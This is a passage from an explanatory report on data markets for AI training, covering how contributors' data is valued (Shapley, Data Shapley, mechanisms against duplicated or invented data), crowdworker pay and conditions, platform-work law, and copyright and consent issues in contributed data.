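One solution is to give the buyer a small random sample. Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on samples in a controlled environment and using the results to predict how much the full dataset would help a larger model. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) proposes letting buyers use the data first and then pay what it turned out to be worth, under rules that make understating its value unprofitable. Those rules would be hard to enforce on an AI lab, which could mix the data into a large training run and credit any improvement to something else.

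### The Shapley value

Suppose a buyer has paid for a pooled dataset and the contributors need to divide the money. The Shapley value pays each person the average amount that their data adds, over all possible orders in which people could join. For contributor i out of n, it is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, v(S) is what the group's data is worth, and the sum covers every such group. The fraction with factorials is the share of joining orders in which exactly the people in S come before i.

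Suppose A and B hold identical data worth $60, C holds different data worth $30, and everything together is worth $90. Whichever of A and B joins first adds $60, and the other adds nothing:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
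| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Average | $30 | $30 | $30 |

A simpler rule would pay each person the value the dataset would lose without their data. C would still receive $30, but A and B would get nothing because either can replace the other, so two-thirds of the money would go unpaid.

A serious weakness of the Shapley value is that people can earn more by copying their data. If A opens a second account and submits the same data again, three accounts share the $60. Each gets $20, so A receives $40 and B only $20, and the buyer gains nothing. With k accounts, A receives 60k/(k + 1) dollars, or $54 with nine. B can respond by opening more accounts too, which leaves the buyer to sort through the copies.

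Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), recognised that people could gain by duplicating their data and argued that a data market needs a rule to prevent this. They proposed paying less for data that resembles other people's, but this can also penalise honest contributors whose data happens to be similar.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) examines other rules, including the Banzhaf value, which averages what a person adds to every possible group of the others, counting each group equally. In the example, it first pays everyone $30. After A opens a second account, each of the three identical accounts gets $15, so A still receives $30 in total and has no reason to cheat. But B's pay halves, and $15 of the $90 is left over. If the market raised all payments proportionally to distribute the full $90, A would get $36 and cheating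 would be profitable again.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market in which participants build models together without receiving each other's data, so they cannot resell it. In an ordinary crowd project, checking for duplicate files and limiting people to one account would probably help more than a cleverer payment formula.

### Data Shapley

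In machine learning, the value v(S) of a dataset S can be the accuracy of a model trained on it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proved in *Data Shapley* that the Shapley value is the only way, apart from a scaling factor, to value individual data points that meets three conditions. Data that never changes the model's score gets zero value, data with identical effects gets equal value, and if the overall score is a sum of separate scores, each data point's value is the sum of its values under those scores.

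Calculating it exactly means training a model on every possible group of contributors. Twenty contributors form over a million groups, and each further person doubles the number. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values from random joining orders:

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Add their data one person at a time, retraining the model and recording the change in its score.
3. Once the score is close to that of a model trained on everything, stop and count the remaining people as adding nothing in this order.
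4. Repeat with new orders and average each person's results.

Sampling 300 orders of 100 contributors could still require up to 30,000 training runs. Such estimates may be poor when tens of thousands of people contribute, according to *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility* (2022). If 20,000 people share $20,000, an error of 0.1 per cent of the total in one person's payment is $20, or 20 times the average payment.

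The method is good at finding bad data. In tests on three datasets in which some labels were deliberately wrong, the mislabelled items were among those with the lowest values. It can also reveal which groups a dataset lacks. Ghorbani and Zou valued photographs in a face dataset that was only 21 per cent female, using a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. All the images with negative values showed men, and the most valuable fifth showed women. Removing the images with negative values and giving the valuable ones more weight raised the model's accuracy at identifying gender from 84.1 to 91.5 per cent.

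That result depended on the balanced test set. If nearly all the test photographs had shown men, photographs of women would probably have been worth much less. A buyer who chooses the test set therefore also decides whose data is valuable.

People can also receive a low value through no fault of their own. When Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham the healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. It would be absurd to charge those patients for making the model worse. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, which they consider more useful for understanding data. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), Data Shapley is becoming a standard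 tool for judging data quality.

### Paying for reduced uncertainty

*When Crowdsourcing Meets Data Markets* proposes valuing data by how much it reduces a model's uncertainty. It assumes that the buyer trains a Bayesian model, which includes a measure of its own uncertainty, and buys data from brokers who each represent many data holders.

Suppose two buyers want to estimate the same average, and individual readings have a variance of 100. For a buyer with ten readings, the estimate has a variance of 10, and ten more readings reduce it to 5. For a buyer with 100 readings, the same ten reduce it only from 1 to 0.91. The reduction is 55 times as large for the first buyer, so valuing data by how much it reduces variance accounts for what each buyer already has.

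The proposed market chooses brokers one at a time, favouring those that offer the most value for money. This selection provably achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. Payments to brokers use the Shapley value, adjusted so that no broker loses money by taking part. A separate rule rewards the people behind each broker according to their effort. In tests on two real datasets, the selection came close to the best possible result and did better than existing methods.

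However, lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the example, the variance depends only on the number of readings, so a contributor would earn as much for ten invented readings as for ten real ones.

### Making invented data unprofitable

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, designed a market to keep contributors from profiting by fabricating data. Buyers want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. All contributors can sample from that distribution, and everyone knows its variance and each contributor's cost of collecting samples.

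The broker asks the cheapest contributor for all the readings except one, and buys that one from the second-cheapest. If the two contributors' averages are far apart, both earn less and buyers pay less. A contributor who collects only nine readings and invents 90 more to match them still has an average based on nine readings, which is likely to be further from the other contributor's average than an average of 99 real readings would be.

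Chen and colleagues prove that if one contributor is honest, the other does best by collecting the requested amount of data and reporting it truthfully. Checking costs the broker little. If readings cost $1 from the cheapest contributor and $1.50 from the next, checking adds 50 cents, and no other design can avoid this extra cost.

As with peer prediction, the guarantee fails if people conspire, because two contributors who invent the same average would match perfectly. Chen and colleagues also prove that no useful design can make honesty a contributor's best choice regardless of what the others do.

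Comparing 99 readings with one also makes pay extremely erratic. Suppose the variance is 100, as before, and pay falls in proportion to the squared difference between the averages. The penalty has to be about $98 per squared unit to make it worth collecting all 99 readings at $1 each. The contributor's pay would then have a standard deviation of about $14,000, for readings that cost $99 to collect. Chen and colleagues allow negative individual payments as long as the expected payment is not negative, but few crowdworkers would accept that risk. If each contributor supplied 50 readings instead, the standard deviation would fall to about $140, but the extra cost of checking would rise from 50 cents to $25.

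The assumption that everyone samples the same curve also causes a problem for crowd projects, because a contributor who honestly records an unusual group of people would look like a cheat.

### Buying a less biased dataset

A buyer who cares only about accuracy may get a model that works worse for some groups. Gao, Wang and colleagues designed two methods to avoid this when sellers' biases are unknown (*Surviving in Diverse Biases*, 2024). Both assume that the buyer already has some data and a basic model, and can buy small random samples that record the relevant trait, such as gender.

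The first method buys a sample from every seller, estimates how each dataset would affect accuracy and fairness, and then divides the remaining budget. The second buys in small batches, favouring sellers whose earlier batches helped. The first method limits the chance of a large error in its estimates, but neither method guarantees that the final model will be fair.

Gao and colleagues tested them on US census records from 1994, in which a model had to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They created five imaginary sellers, gave each a different gender bias and corrupted some of the labels. Records cost about one unit of money each. The gap below measures how differently the model's predictions treated men and women with the same actual income class:

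| Buying method | Accuracy, budget 1,000 | Gap | Accuracy, budget 10,000 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal spending on each seller | 60.4% | 17.9 points | 77.0% | 5.0 points |
| Sampling first, accuracy only | 72.7% | 13.3 points | 78.2% | 7.0 points |
| Sampling first, accuracy and fairness | 72.8% | 3.0 points | 77.6% | 1.2 points |
| Small batches, accuracy and fairness | 75.9% | 9.4 points | 77.8% | 2.2 points |

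With the small budget, considering fairness cut the gap by 77 per cent without reducing accuracy. With the large budget, it reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point. The choice between fairness and accuracy may be harder in real markets, because Gao and colleagues had added a copy of every record with the gender reversed before drawing the test set. Gender therefore could not help predict income in the test set, and ignoring it reduced accuracy only slightly.

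### Equal pay, effort or contribution

Buying data fairly still leaves open what is fair to its contributors. Suppose ten people record speech and share $1,000. Nine have a common accent and supply interchangeable recordings, while the tenth has a rare accent. Everyone works for an hour except two of the nine, who need two hours because they have old phones.

| Rule | Common accent, one hour | Common accent, two hours | Rare accent |
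| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal pay | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Pay by effort | $83 | $167 | $83 |
| Pay by contribution, rare accent worth $300 | $78 | $78 | $300 |
| Pay by contribution, rare accent worth $50 | $106 | $106 | $50 |

Equal pay is easy to understand and favours people whose data is common and quick to supply. Paying by effort favours people with slow equipment or difficult tasks, but the requester has to measure effort, and paying by recorded time can reward dawdling.

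Paying by contribution favours people with rare data only if the requester wants that data. A company that sells to speakers of the common accent may put little value on recordings from someone with a rare accent, even though that person did the same work as most other contributors. Contributors also bear a risk they can't judge, because only the requester knows what data it already has. The requester could instead pay everyone for their time, then use measures such as data Shapley to decide whom to recruit next and offer a bonus for data it lacks.

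### What real markets do

According to *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022), no data marketplace at the time supported payments based on the Shapley value. Public deals since then suggest that ordinary bargaining still sets most prices. Jia and colleagues collected 73 deals and found that 57 did not disclose the amount. Where they could find terms, buyers often paid a lump sum, which does not depend on how useful the data turns out to be.

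Only six of the 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and the amount was disclosed for only one of those, at $2,500. Disclosed amounts for the deals without revenue sharing totalled $677.3 million. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero, but the true total could be much higher because the amounts for the other five revenue-sharing deals are undisclosed. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas counted any payment to creators, not only revenue sharing, and found it in 7 of 24 major deals.

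Buyers measure contribution when they choose suppliers. Huxiu reports that Chinese AI companies have begun calculating the return on the data they buy and running ablations, which means training a model with and without a dataset to see what it adds. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Ablation applies the simpler rule from the earlier example to whole companies, so a supplier whose data duplicates another's can look worthless.

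Numerai, the hedge fund described in the previous section, comes closer to paying individuals by contribution, because part of its payout depends on how much a prediction adds to the combined forecast. It can score every prediction against later share prices, and contributors can see the results. People who sell recordings to an AI lab have no such check, so they would have to trust the lab's account of how much their data helped, and the lab would save money by understating it.

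## Pay and working conditions of contributors

Most paid contributors receive a fee per task or per hour, regardless of what their data is later worth. Their real hourly earnings are hard to measure because platforms record completed tasks but not the time people spend searching for tasks, waiting or doing unpaid work.

### What people earned on Mechanical Turk

The most quoted figure for pay on Mechanical Turk is about $2 an hour. It comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers’ Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Hara, Adams and colleagues, which recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017, using a browser extension the workers had chosen to install. Only 4 per cent of the workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more work.

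Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, estimated average pay at $6.85 an hour in late 2019. They were all affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run online studies, and used its records of more than 26 million tasks.

Much of the gap comes from what each team averaged:

| Figure | Period | Dollars per hour |
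| --- | --- | --- |
| Median worker (Hara and colleagues) | 2014–2017 | 1.77 to 2.11 |
| Mean over workers (Hara and colleagues) | 2014–2017 | 3.13 to 3.48 |
| Mean over tasks (Hara and colleagues) | 2014–2017 | 5.66 |
| Mean over tasks (Moss and colleagues) | Late 2015 | 5.48 |
| Mean over tasks (Moss and colleagues) | Late 2019 | 6.85 |

The two teams' averages over tasks nearly agree for the years when their data overlap. Such averages are high partly because a quick, well-paid task counts as much as a long, badly paid one. Suppose someone earns 10 cents for a task that takes 30 seconds, then 50 cents for one that takes 29.5 minutes. The hourly rates are $12 and about $1.02, which average $6.51, but the person has earned 60 cents in half an hour, or $1.20 an hour.

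Moss and colleagues prefer the mean because the median hourly pay across tasks ignores the occasional well-paid task. Their objection is fair, but dividing each worker's total pay by their total time would count those tasks without giving them too much weight.

The median worker's hourly wage also depends on what counts as working time. Many workers accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, and the $1.77 figure counts the time on each task from acceptance, even when tasks overlap. Counting overlapping time only once gives $2.11. Including gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowers this to $1.99, but still leaves out longer searches for work. Hara and colleagues write that the median rises to $3.18 if unpaid work is ignored. But that median is taken over stretches of work rather than workers, so comparing it with the $2 figure exaggerates the effect of unpaid time.

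### Evidence since 2025

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. These workers were employed by contractors that supply large technology companies. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

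Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.59 an hour, and someone who waits eight earns $11.76.

AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and TechEquity campaigns on labour issues. People with complaints may have been more willing to answer their survey, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. The survey is still good evidence that these problems exist in a rich country, among people doing regular work.

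Evidence from Kenya comes mostly from individual accounts. The AFP report *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025) quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with 800 members. The report says that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI says its hourly rates at least match the minimum wage in every country where it operates.

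These statements conflict, and neither comes with records of how long people worked. Payment per task may explain part of the disagreement. If a platform expects a task to take two minutes and pays 10 cents, it can call the rate $3 an hour, but a worker who needs 20 minutes earns 30 cents an hour. Others could check a platform's claim if it published the distribution of completion times.

Posada, a sociologist at Yale, studied Venezuelans who took up data work during their country's economic collapse. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports that the fieldwork began in 2020, after a colleague noticed unexpectedly heavy traffic from Venezuela to data-work platforms, and took place entirely online because of the pandemic. Posada argues that the platforms profit from economic crises. A crisis can make even a few dollars attractive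 and leaves people less able to refuse bad terms. His research is better evidence of how platforms find cheap labour than of what they pay in 2026.

Expert networks pay far more, but the work may be irregular. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star, reports that Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is an average of about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the $90 an hour advertised for some specialist roles. These contractors are fewer than 1 per cent of the experts Mercor claims to have in its network.

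High pay may not make up for the work that some contributors expect to lose to AI. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36 per cent of workers believed that they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52 per cent believed that they were training it to do other people's. These beliefs help explain why a lawyer may want more for an hour of training a model than for an hour of ordinary legal work.

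### How costs and risks reach workers

Requesters who don't pay for qualification tests pass the cost of screening to applicants. If a test takes half an hour and 15 per cent of applicants pass, finding each successful applicant takes 3.3 hours of testing, which would cost $40 at $12 an hour. Most of that unpaid time comes from people who don't get the job. Turkopticon's *Fair payment* lists unpaid qualification tests and time spent searching for work among the costs that requesters should consider when setting pay.

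Workers whose tasks are rejected lose the payment and can also lose access to future work, because many Mechanical Turk requesters accepted only people with an approval rate above 95 per cent. If a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester rejects 60 tasks at once, the worker's rate falls to 94.3 per cent. The worker then needs about 140 further approvals to get back to 95 per cent, and many of the better tasks are closed to them until they do.

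Kauffman, who became an organiser with Turkopticon in 2020, describes such mass rejections. Faulty algorithms also suspended accounts, and security systems could ban people who shared an internet address, including members of the same household. Workers could complain, but on Mechanical Turk the requester alone decided whether to pay.

Contributors also risk losing their work suddenly. Mechanical Turk closed 36 days after the first public notice, and workers in more than 200 countries lost whatever income they still earned there. They also lost approval records that had taken years to build and counted only on that platform.

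Contributors classed as contractors typically have no right to a minimum wage, paid leave or severance pay, and they may owe more tax than employees. A US contractor who earns $15 an hour owes about $2.12 of it in Social Security and Medicare taxes, before deductions. An employee on the same wage pays $1.15, because the employer pays the rest.

Software can also control the pace and content of the work. More than half of the US workers who received an estimated time for each task said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. In Kenya, Michael Geoffrey Asia chatted with lonely people who may have thought they were talking to an AI companion, while an algorithm determined which personality he adopted. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia also spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia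 is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association.

Kanyugi described having to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them, without any mental health support. On Mechanical Turk, the typical US worker surveyed by Moss and colleagues said that 1 per cent of tasks contained disturbing content. Both accounts can be true, because platforms can give most workers none of this material and a few workers almost nothing else. Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to find out how many people do such work, because those who sign them may be afraid to answer a survey.

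Pay also varies by country. AFP interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents a task on five platforms, while another Scale AI subsidiary, Outlier, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists. Much of that difference reflects skills, but even identical work may pay less in a poorer country. The lower rate can still be good by local standards, but it is harder to defend when the requester also expects contributors to buy equipment at international prices or wait for hours without pay.

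### Why people choose this work

Moss and colleagues surveyed a total of 4,094 US Mechanical Turk workers in two surveys, in December 2019 and March 2020. They drew random samples from people who had recently completed a task, including beginners, whom ordinary surveys on the platform tend to miss. In the first survey, 56 per cent regarded the work as paid leisure, 37 per cent as a part-time job and fewer than 8 per cent as a full-time job. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the amount of stress involved, compared with about 70 per cent of US workers generally.

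Among the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed, 65 per cent felt underpaid, though about 60 per cent were satisfied with their pay, compared with 78 per cent of US workers. Nearly three-quarters of those who called Mechanical Turk a full-time job preferred it to a full-time shop or restaurant job at typical pay. Working from home and flexible hours were the most common reasons for using the platform.

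These surveys give a much better picture of ordinary workers than a few interviews would, but they could not include people who had quit in frustration or lost their accounts. Only about one in nine of the least experienced people invited to the first survey answered it. CloudResearch also had a commercial interest in showing that Mechanical Turk was an ethical place to do research.

About 14 per cent said that physical or mental health problems made it hard to work elsewhere. If the same share applied to all 43,274 people on the sampling list, that would be about 6,000 people. Moss and colleagues compare a similar figure with the 26 per cent of Americans who have a disability, and conclude that the platform did not attract a disproportionate number of disabled people. But the two figures measure different things, because many disabled people have no trouble finding ordinary jobs.

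Kauffman started working on Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a serious illness, when few jobs allowed people to work from home, and writes that this left "no meaningful choice". A preference for Mechanical Turk over a restaurant job shows that losing the platform could make someone worse off, but not that the pay was fair, because a person who can't leave home may accept almost any rate.

### Platform-work law

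The most important new rules, an international treaty and a European directive, do not yet protect many data workers. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, and the United States voted against, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and includes both employees and the self-employed. It binds only countries that ratify it. Because it takes effect twelve months after the second ratification, it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. Its rules would address some of the problems described above better than others:

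| Problem | What ratifying countries must do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong employment status | Classify workers mainly by the facts of their work and pay | National law still decides who is an employee |
| Low pay | Ensure that employees earn any applicable minimum wage | Countries need only consider extending this to contractors |
| Unpaid waiting | No specific rule | Whether waiting counts as work |
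| Withheld pay or a suspended account | Give workers access to a review of automated decisions | A rejection by a human requester may fall outside this rule |
| Harmful work | Prevent work-related illness and let people leave serious, imminent danger | Disturbing images are not mentioned |

Countries must also provide fair ways to settle disputes, which could help workers when a requester manually rejects good work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that the flexible wording may encourage countries to ratify but could leave some workers unprotected because of how national law classifies them.

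The EU's Platform Work Directive creates what the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls a rebuttable presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also gives workers the right to information about automated systems and to human review of important decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

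Under the EU Platform Work Directive, an expert network that assigns shifts, tracks time and tells people how to work seems more likely to trigger the presumption of employment than a marketplace where people pick tasks whenever they like. Marketplace workers may therefore remain contractors even if they are paid less. The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect an annotator in Nairobi who works for a European company.

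EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names alongside those three. Stawiska adds that unions fear some other countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

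### Lawsuits in the United States and Kenya

Kauffman notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for data workers, and AFP reports that Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation. Workers in both countries have therefore relied on general law.

AFP reported in October 2025 that several US lawsuits against Scale AI were in progress. Workers accused the company of failing to pay them, misclassifying them as contractors or exposing them to traumatic material without adequate protection. Some said they had to discuss suicide and murder with a chatbot. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but said it warns people about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time and offers mental health support.

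The right to stop protects workers only if they can afford to use it. A contractor who refuses a distressing task and waits an hour for another loses an hour's income. Paying for that hour would make it easier to refuse, whether or not the courts classify contractors as employees.

Koebler reports that workers in Kenya have repeatedly sued Sama, a San Francisco company that has supplied Meta and OpenAI, over low pay and psychological harm. Content moderators have also taken legal action against Meta in Kenya, Ghana and Spain. Moderators decide what may stay on a website and, like data labellers, may have to look at violent images all day, so a ruling in their favour could matter for labellers too. None of these complaints by itself proves that a company broke the law.

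### Do fairer terms improve the data?

Hara and colleagues cite research linking poor working conditions to low-quality work and high staff turnover. Insufficient training could help explain this link, since 87 per cent of respondents to the US survey said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. But the survey did not measure the accuracy of their work, and a link between conditions and quality doesn't prove that better conditions would improve the work.

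The experiments described earlier are more useful because they changed the pay terms and measured the results. In the search for planets, workers paid by the minute did better than those paid by the graph, but each real dip they found cost about 27 per cent more. An unconditional bonus improved proofreading, while guaranteeing the basic pay for finding a single typo made it worse.

Greater security can therefore reduce workers' effort, at least in a short job for a stranger. Fairer terms also often cost the requester something, and requesters who are promised that these terms will always pay for themselves have an excuse to drop them when they don't.

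Paying for waiting time and rejected work can add only modestly to costs. For someone with 29 paid hours a week, paying for three hours of waiting would add about 10 per cent to wages, though eight hours would add 28 per cent. US Mechanical Turk workers reported an average rejection rate of 5.7 per cent, so paying for rejected work would have added roughly 6 per cent, assuming this did not attract more careless workers. A requester worried about carelessness could pay for a worker's first rejected batch, explain the mistakes and then decide whether to offer more work.

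Paying for tests makes most sense when annotators stay for a long time. The $40 of testing in the earlier example adds $1 an hour if the successful applicant works for 40 hours, but $10 an hour if they leave after four. A requester with a long project could test whether better terms, such as paid waiting time, reduce turnover by offering them to a random half of the annotators, then comparing how long each group stays and the cost per correct label.

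## Copyright, consent and privacy in contributed data

Paid contributors usually give up their rights in what they make when they accept a platform's terms. But those terms can transfer only the rights the contributor has, and many contributed items include someone else's words, photograph or voice. Privacy law also protects anyone who can be identified from an item, so a requester can own a recording outright and still not be allowed to use it for some purposes.

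### Who owns a recorded sentence

Say that Marta writes a sentence and Kofi reads it aloud into his phone. Lena types out what he said and labels the clip "clear speech", and a company adds it to a dataset of a million clips. Several rights may apply:

| Part | Possible right | Who holds it at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence | Copyright, if it is original enough | Marta |
| Kofi's reading | A performer's right in many countries | Kofi |
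| The sound file | Copyright or a recording producer's right | Whoever made or arranged the recording |
| The transcript | Usually nothing new if it is word for word | Nobody |
| The label | Usually none | Nobody |
| The dataset | Copyright in an original selection or arrangement, and possibly the EU database right | The company |

The main US rule on originality comes from the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist v. Rural*. Rural, a telephone company, had put fictitious entries in its directory to catch anyone who copied it. Feist's directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four of the fakes, but Feist won. The court held that names and numbers are facts, that alphabetical order is not creative, and that hard work does not earn a copyright.

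If the instructions are good, careful annotators should all produce nearly the same label, which leaves hardly any room for creativity. An annotator who spends an hour tracing a tumour therefore has little more claim to copyright in the result than one who clicks "dog". Longer contributions, such as a chatbot answer or a detailed grading rubric, will often qualify because the threshold for originality is "extremely low", as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* points out.

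Copyright may or may not protect a single sentence. The US Copyright Office refuses to register short phrases, but the EU's top court ruled in 2009 that even an 11-word newspaper extract could be protected. The international treaties on performers' rights cover people who perform literary or artistic works, so a contributor who reads a line from a novel has a stronger claim to those rights than one who describes their breakfast.

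The EU database right protects investment rather than creativity. Someone who spends a substantial amount on obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it for 15 years, but the EU's top court ruled in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that money spent creating the data does not count. Buying people's old photographs seems to count as obtaining data, while paying people to record new sentences may count as creating it, so two equally expensive projects could get different protection. The right generally covers only makers based in the European Economic Area.

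Contributors who submit AI-generated answers may have no copyright to transfer. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright does not protect purely AI-generated text, and that writing a prompt generally does not make someone the author of the output. A client who pays a specialist for exclusive rights and receives a chatbot's answer may therefore be unable to stop others from copying it.

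### What each licence leaves the contributor

Projects use a few standard arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | What others can do | What the contributor keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-domain dedication (CC0) | Common Voice | Use it for anything, without credit | The same freedom to use it as everyone else |
| Open licence with conditions | Aya, OpenAssistant | Use it for anything if they keep the required notices | Copyright, and the right to license it elsewhere |
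| Exclusive licence | Neon's 2025 terms | Whatever Neon allows | Ownership in name, but no right to license it elsewhere |
| Full assignment | Mechanical Turk | Whatever the client allows | Usually only the payment |

One dataset can combine several licences. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with 21 AI models, people can reuse the participants' words commercially if they give credit, but can use the models' replies only for non-commercial purposes. Credit under an open licence tends to go to the project, so few people who use Aya will name any of its 2,997 registered contributors.

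CC0 is permanent, so Mozilla can leave a clip out of the next version of Common Voice but cannot cancel the permission for copies that people have already downloaded. CC0 also waives contributors' publicity and privacy rights in their likeness as far as the law allows, but contributors keep any EU data-protection rights they have.

The effect of an assignment depends on the country and the type of work. German law does not let authors transfer copyright, so a client there gets an exclusive licence instead. In the United States, authors can normally cancel an assignment after 35 years, unless the work was "made for hire", in which case it belonged to the client from the start. A freelancer's work can be made for hire only if it is of certain kinds and both sides agree in writing. These kinds include translations, tests and answer material for tests, so a benchmark question may well qualify.

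Some contributors lose much more than others when they assign all their rights to the requester. An annotator who judges answer B better than answer A loses little, because the judgement is useless without the two answers, which the requester already has. Someone who records 20 hours of a rare language could have sold those recordings to several buyers. A non-exclusive licence would be fairer for that kind of work, and it would still let the requester train its models.

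### Material that contributors do not own

A contributor who pastes in a textbook page cannot give the requester any right to use it. The same is true of many photographs, because copyright normally belongs to the photographer, not the person pictured. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph of themselves may need permission from the friend who took it. Sony lost about a fifth of the images delivered for FHIBE because of faulty consent or copyright forms.

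Work documents are riskier still. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the expert network Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs for OpenAI to use in evaluating AI agents. They wanted files such as Word documents, spreadsheets and code repositories, rather than summaries. The instructions told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for this. An intellectual property lawyer told Wired that a lab taking this approach was putting itself "at great risk", because it relied on contractors to decide what was confidential.

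Removing names from a file does not change who owns it. An employer usually owns what its staff write at work, and a spreadsheet can reveal a trade secret without naming anybody. A former contractor may also be unable to ask the company for permission without revealing the plan to sell the file.

Contributor agreements typically make contributors promise that they have the right to submit the material, and often require them to cover the requester's losses if they do not. These terms divide the cost between contributor and requester, but they do not bind a former employer with a claim to the material, who can sue either or both. If a specialist earns $270 for three hours spent preparing files and a former employer wins $200,000, the specialist probably can't pay. The requester would bear most of the cost, and the specialist could face bankruptcy. A requester can avoid this by paying specialists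 to create realistic documents from scratch, though these would take longer to make and might leave out the awkward details of real work.

Some data companies buy such records from businesses instead. Huxiu reports that Chinese suppliers look for the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies, and that one of them, Humanlaya, wants companies that had about 100 people at their peak. Buying the records from the company covers only some of the rights in them. Its files may contain customers' confidential documents, and its employees wrote their messages without expecting an AI developer to train on them.

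### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The leading US case on copied material in training data is about an annotation project. ROSS Intelligence, a legal search start-up, wanted to compete with Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to ROSS, so ROSS turned to a contractor called LegalEase.

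In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Westlaw's editors had therefore, in effect, supplied many of the questions and labels.

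The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware gave an example in its 2025 opinion. A Westlaw headnote summarised what *Feist* says about originality, and the memo writer turned it into a question, changing almost nothing else. The Supreme Court's own sentence was longer and worded differently, so the writer had clearly copied the headnote.

The court compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and found that 2,243 had been copied so plainly that no jury was needed. Thomson Reuters had claimed infringement of 21,787 headnotes, and the rest must go to trial, according to ABA Journal. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, said in 2023 that protection depended on how closely a headnote followed the opinion. By 2025 he had changed his mind and compared the writer of a headnote to a sculptor.

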